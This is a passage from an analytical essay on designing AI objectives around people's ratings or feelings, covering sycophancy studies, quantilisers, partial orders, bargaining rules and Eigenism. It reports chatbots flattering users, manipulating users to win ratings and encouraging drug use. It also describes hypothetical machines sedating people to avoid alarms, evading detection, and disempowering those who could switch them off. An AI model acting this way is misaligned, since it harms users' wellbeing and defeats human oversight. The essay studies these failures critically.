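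In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The flattering chatbot consistently left people feeling better after a conversation than the neutral one did. Over the three weeks, however, its users reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect seemed to depend on how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did.

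When another 500 people tried all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. If a company gave everyone the most popular chatbot, nearly half would get one they hadn't chosen. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar division in online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9% of the discussions raised serious concerns, such as the chatbot validating harmful thoughts, but some users valued the same behaviour as emotional support.

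Beyond some point, more flattery doesn't seem to win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how well one language model, given different instructions, held to correct answers when a user kept pressing a wrong one. It ended up correct 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to flatter heavily. In a study, 200 participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the default, by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't rate the heavily flattering version significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time.

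Flattery also did no detectable harm to people's work. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. The accurate version may have lost approval because of its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. But Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement and found that warmth made almost no difference, which suggests people were responding mainly to the agreement.

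### What developers proposed instead

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and block a release over a model's behaviour even when ratings looked good. The last two measures address the failure more directly because they don't depend on users' approval.

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps only if people come to notice the harm. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, so a company that surveyed them at the end would still have concluded that it was doing well. Continued use has a similar weakness as a signal. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, so training on continued use might favour many of the same replies.

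OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, saying that one default couldn't suit 500 million people. Offering a choice partly avoids the need to combine everyone's preferences and would serve people who want to be challenged, but it would also let people choose flattery. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the harm came from a kind of personalisation, because the model gave each user whatever that user rewarded.

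Companies can also train models on something other than approval. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often train models on examples generated from written principles about how they should behave, although human feedback remains central. They argue for systems that support people's ability to judge and act for themselves. Cheng and colleagues want developers to consider long-term social outcomes, which could include the effect on Ben. Both proposals require someone to decide what counts as a good outcome for people instead of relying on ratings.

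### How close the comparison is

A rating records a user's judgement of a reply, which can differ from how the reply made them feel. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a correct tax calculation that gave them no pleasure, or a thumbs-down to bad news that later saved them money. A machine that tracked people's feelings all day would have much better evidence of them, and might detect the misery of someone whose drug use it had encouraged. But the encouragement felt good at the time and the misery could come months later, so the machine would still have to connect the two.

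These chatbots are also far weaker than a superintelligence. They could influence people only through conversation, and OpenAI could replace its model within about a day of deciding to. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train over longer conversations were unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. Their results show that pooled ratings can reward manipulation, but not how much a far more capable system would manipulate people.

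The chatbots also could not create or kill anyone, so these cases provide no direct evidence about the incentives to change the size of the population. The nearest equivalent is that if people who dislike a chatbot stop using it, its average approval rises, just as Chen's death raised the average score. A company could keep counting the people who left, but it would have to decide what score to give them, as Hibbard did with the dead.

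## Objectives that do not maximise one total

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would be willing to block a release because of other evidence, even when users' ratings looked good. Designers of a more powerful machine could also measure people's feelings without telling it to maximise their total, average or minimum. Each way of doing this avoids some of the failures described so far but has drawbacks.

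### Leaving some outcomes unranked

In the first version of Eckersley's uncertain objectives, a machine can judge that one outcome is better than another, that they are equally good, or that it can't compare them. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order. Designers could, for example, let the machine rank one outcome above another only when the total, average, minimum and sum of square roots of people's signals are all higher. It would then give Chen the drug that cures him, because this raises all four. It couldn't rank P and Q, because P has the higher total and average, while Q has the higher minimum and sum of square roots.

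Leaving some outcomes unranked also offers a way around Arrhenius's impossibility theorem. The five worlds in its proof form a circle, in which each world is at least as good as the next and world 5 is better than world 1. No complete ranking can contain such a circle. Eckersley proves that the machine must leave at least two of the comparisons open to avoid it. If the machine leaves open only the comparison between worlds 4 and 5, world 5 is still better than world 1, which is at least as good as worlds 2, 3 and 4. World 5 is therefore better than world 4, so the pair is ranked after all. Eckersley ties each comparison to a different condition, so at least two of the conflicting conditions stay uncertain.

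In the second version, the machine assigns a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the five comparisons, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 20% or more. For a circle of n comparisons, the bound is 1/n.

The machine still has to act when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing favours whichever policy is already in place. Treating unranked options as equally good can be worse, because the machine might switch from P to Q, and then from Q to a policy that matches P except that Ana scores 8.5 instead of 9. The four rules conflict on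 each switch, so the machine could make both, but the final policy is worse for Ana than P and better for nobody. To prevent this, the machine would have to remember the options it had passed up.

If the machine estimates the probability that each option is better, it can act when one option has a large enough lead and otherwise ask. If it required a lead of 30 percentage points and gave P a 60% chance of being better, P would lead by only 20 points, so the machine would ask. Asking is practical for a few large decisions, but not for millions of small ones a day.

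Uncertainty about which aggregation rule is right doesn't help when the rules agree. All four rank a world where electrodes hold everyone's signal at 10 highest, so a machine that was uncertain only between these rules would install the electrodes without asking anyone. Designers would also have to make it uncertain whether a signal of 10 is good for the person.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, except those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and the exception may be large, since people who might switch an agent off threaten almost any objective it could have.

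### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If an average signal of 7 is good enough, it could accept either better hospitals or electrodes that produce that average, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the hospitals.

A quantiliser limits the machine in a more useful way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces this design by its researcher Jessica Taylor and motivates it with the example of a machine that maximises its stock-market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that, say, a sensible person would take each action. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the base probabilities.

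Suppose civil servants have proposed 1,000 plans for making a country happier, and the base distribution gives each the same probability. One plan, which puts electrodes in everyone's brain, has the highest measured score but a true value of 0. The other 999 have an average true value of 5, and the measurements rank them correctly. The best 99 of them average 7, and the best nine average 8.

| q | Plans the machine picks from | Chance of electrodes | Expected true value |
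|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 7.2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The last row corresponds to a maximiser. The expected value is slightly higher at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.1, but only because the electrodes count as 0. If they counted as −100, the expected value would be 5.9 at q = 0.1 and −2.8 at q = 0.01.

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was there. *When to use quantilization* explains why a quantiliser achieves the highest expected score possible under this limit. It raises the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as the limit allows, working down from the best until the probabilities sum to one.

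The limit also reduces the damage from a poor aggregation rule. When Chen was ten times as efficient as nine other people, a machine that maximised the total gave him 92 of the 100 units. If the base distribution contained only budgets that gave everyone between 5 and 20 units, a quantiliser using the total would still favour Chen, but could give him at most 20. If it used the minimum, it would favour the others, within the same bounds.

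This protection weakens with repetition. A 1% chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance over 100 independent decisions. The design also rules out most of what a superintelligence could do. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants but may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. A quantiliser that picked from civil servants' plans would miss any cure that no civil servant would propose. *explained simply quantilizers* says the design trades capability for safety and is still theoretical.

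### Feelings as evidence or as a warning

Designers could also use affective signals only as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's expressed preferences are information about what they care about, and that an AI shouldn't treat those preferences as its target. Their argument is about preferences, but it applies to feelings at least as well. A widow's grief is unpleasant, yet she might be horrified by a pill that removed it. A machine with a wider model of what she values could treat her low signal as a sign that she loved her husband. In someone whose carer has started to hit them, the same signal would be a sign of abuse.

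This removes the machine's incentive to use electrodes, because a signal it produces directly is no longer evidence that a life is going well. But the machine still needs an objective, and if that objective is the sum of what everyone values, the problem of comparing different people's values returns. Sarma and Hay's starting assumption about mammals would help the machine interpret the signals, but not weigh one person's values against another's.

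A more modest use of the signals is to alert a human reviewer when, for example, someone's signal stays three points below their usual level for a month. This compares people only with their own past, the best-supported kind of comparison. It would have caught the harm to the two vulnerable chatbot users whose scores fell from 6 to 1 while the average rose.

It would miss Chen if he had always scored 2. An alarm for low scores would catch him, but only if a 2 means roughly the same level of feeling in everyone. Reviewers would also have to deal with false alarms. If a system harmed 100 of 10,000 people, and the alarm went off for 90 of them and for 5% of the others, only 90 of the 585 alarms would be genuine.

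The alarm also must not affect the machine's reward. A machine that lost reward for each alarm could sedate people to prevent alarms, and one that gained reward for relieving distress could cause distress in order to relieve it. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans get satisfaction from killing the anteaters that threaten their ants, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. Even if the alarm is not used in training, developers who keep the version that sets off the fewest alarms are selecting partly for systems that avoid detection.

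### Agreement in place of aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against having one AI system estimate everyone's preferences and maximise their combined satisfaction. They argue that people's preferences may not be comparable, and that planning for all of humanity is computationally intractable, while markets and other decentralised arrangements can sometimes do the same work with exponentially less computation. They also think that the project is politically infeasible, because no developer who could realistically build an impartial planner has an incentive to do so, and that an attempt would be more likely to impose its creators' values on everyone else.

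These reasons don't all apply equally to feelings. The first is somewhat weaker, because brain research might partly reveal how intense a pain is. Sensors would also give a planner information it would otherwise lack, though it would still have to predict how billions of people would feel under each plan. The political objection applies in full, since whoever controlled the sensors and the weights would have enormous power.

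Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role, much as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a related project, led by Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, that treats alignment as partly a civic task. Affective signals could inform such negotiations, but agreement depends on people's judgements about whether to accept an offer. Like Hibbard's repair, this approach therefore moves away from affect.

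Bargaining theory's best-known formula for a fair agreement, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose that without a deal Ana, Ben and Chen would score 5, 5 and 1. Their gains are 4, 2 and 1 under P, with a product of 8, and 1, 2 and 3 under Q, with a product of 6, so the formula selects P. Doubling all of Chen's scores, including the one without a deal, doubles both products, so the formula still selects P. It therefore needs no exchange rate between people's points. It also has no utility monster of Nozick's kind. If 100 units are divided among ten people who would have nothing without a deal, the formula gives each of them ten, however efficient Chen is.

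The formula also guarantees that nobody ends up below their starting position. But that position affects the result. If Ana would score 3 without a deal instead of 5, the products are 12 for P and 18 for Q, so she loses the policy she prefers because her alternative is worse. A powerful machine that maximised the product could raise its score by making everyone's starting position worse. Designers would have to fix a fair starting position in advance, which requires much of the moral judgement that the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

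A simpler guarantee sets a floor on each person's resources and maximises the total signal subject to that floor. With a floor of five units, the nine less efficient people get five each and Chen gets 55 instead of 92. Each of the nine people's signals rises from 1.9 to 4.5, and the total falls from 209 to 189. The machine would give the nine no more than the floor, so their lives would depend on how high the designers set it.

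Some people, such as young children and those not yet born, can't bargain, and others may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system where this has little effect on anyone else. Where one group's system could seriously harm another group, they offer only the hope that both will accept at least minimal safety standards.

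### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes avoiding most conflicts by giving each person a simulated universe that adjusts to their values. Someone could be a king there, or face constant danger, without affecting anyone else, because the other inhabitants would be characters with no experiences. He argues that this is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they value.

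The AI running Ana's universe needs only her signals, so it never has to compare them with Chen's. But Yampolskiy acknowledges that satisfaction is hard to measure and that the measures are easy to abuse. He suggests asking people for feedback inside the simulation and while they watch a recording of themselves from outside. He also assumes that the AI won't tamper with its user to improve the feedback, so his proposal doesn't address the error that Hibbard conceded.

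The universes would still share physical computers. Yampolskiy has a superintelligence allocate resources among the universes, and lists this as an unsolved concern, along with protecting the computers from people who want to sabotage other universes. If Chen gained ten times as much as Ana from each unit of computing, maximising the total would again give him most of it. Equal shares would avoid the need to measure either person's gains, but would still be a choice about distribution.

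People also care about one another. Ana may want to live with the real Ben while he wants to live elsewhere, and giving them separate universes cannot satisfy both. Yampolskiy allows people to share a universe if they accept a common set of values, and he includes a "divorce" option. If Ana chose a simulated Ben instead and he turned out to have feelings, the machine would have created another person whose interests counted.

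### Weighting care by connection

Eigenism keeps a sum but gives up equal weights. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent judge an outcome by

S = Σ c(i) × w(i), summed over every being i that has wellbeing

Here w(i) is the being's wellbeing, which could be pleasure, and c(i) is its connectedness, the share of the agent's identity that it carries in memories, relationships and values. Beings that carry the same information split the credit for it, so a private memory shared by two people counts for more than knowledge that millions have. The formula becomes egoism if the agent counts only itself, and the total rule if it counts everyone equally. The AI Frontiers essay against utilitarianism presents Eigenism as the alternative because it usually agrees with common-sense morality.

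The weights protect existing people from strangers who use resources more efficiently. Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago selling the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human's. He thinks this would betray the city, because the machine has no connection to it.

The weights also limit the value of creating people. A community's connectedness adds up to 1. Suppose 1,000 people score 9, and a fifth of what connects them is generic, such as a common language. If the machine adds a million strangers who score 1 and share only that generic part, they take nearly all of its weight. The community's score then falls by about 0.2 × (9 − 1) = 1.6, so the machine would have no reason to create them.

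The same arithmetic gives a bad result when lives are bad. If the 1,000 people scored −10, adding a million at −9 would raise the score by about 0.2. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a reply to the proposal, points out that this repeats a failure of the average rule. It adds that if many copies of a man were already being tortured, creating 100,000 more would hardly affect the score, because the copies would split his weight.

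The reply also denies that similarity matters morally in itself. If two people were identical except that one shared Ana's favourite colour, Eigenism would give her more reason to care about that one. The reply also objects to how much more the theory counts a person's own wellbeing than a stranger's. Hendrycks estimates a person's connectedness to themselves at 0.577, to their spouse at 0.093, and to a foreign stranger at 6.3 × 10⁻¹³. The reply says that a person matters to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does, but Hendrycks's estimates give a ratio of more than 900 billion. According to the reply, it is absurd that enjoying one meal could matter more than feeding everyone in India.

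Hendrycks calls his connectedness estimates illustrative and says they rest partly on informed guesses. He also argues that cruelty to strangers damages the cooperation everyone relies on, and that strangers matter more together than individually. But by his estimates, all 7.8 billion foreign strangers have a combined connectedness of 0.0049, so a one-point gain for every one of them would count for less than a gain of a hundredth of a point for oneself.

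For AI, the weights given to people also depend on whose identity is measured. Hendrycks wants AI systems to build long, private histories with particular people, so that a system that harmed those people would lose part of itself. He worries that one generic system serving hundreds of millions of people would be connected to none of them. But an AI with close ties to one person would have little reason to protect someone else from that person.

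For public decisions, Hendrycks measures each person's connection to the community instead. A powerful optimiser could then raise the score by changing those connections. If Ana, Ben and Chen each carry a third of the community's pattern, P scores 6. If Ana learned most of what Chen knew about the community and he then forgot it, his share might fall to 0.1 and hers rise to 0.57. P's score would rise to 7.6, although nobody felt any better.

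### Whether refusing to aggregate hides the weights

Defenders of aggregation can reply that every policy affecting many people trades some people's interests against others'. A machine that chooses Q over P acts as if each of Chen's points were worth at least 1.5 of Ana's, even if no one wrote that number down. Public bodies already make such trade-offs. Eckersley notes that Britain's National Health Service assigns a value to each quality-adjusted year of life, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency values reductions in risk by what people would pay for them.

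Harsanyi's theorem makes the reply more general. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, an AI system that meets the theorem's premises must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, provided that everyone shares the same beliefs. Refusing to aggregate might therefore only hide the weights, for example in a quantiliser's base distribution or in the starting position for a bargain.

This is a good reason to publish the trade-offs a machine makes, so that the people who lose by them can object. But some alternatives have no fixed set of weights. The theorem requires a complete ranking, which partial orders don't provide, and a quantiliser picks at random among options with different scores. Under Nash's formula, a small extra gain counts for less the more a person has already gained, so the weights change from one decision to the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree much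 more easily on norms than on one scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

The fact that everyone can see the weights does not mean a powerful machine should maximise the weighted sum. A health service can use the value it places on a year of life to choose between two drugs, but the law stops it from killing one patient for organs that would give five others more years. A superintelligence whose only objective was to maximise the total value of those years would have no such limit unless its designers added one.
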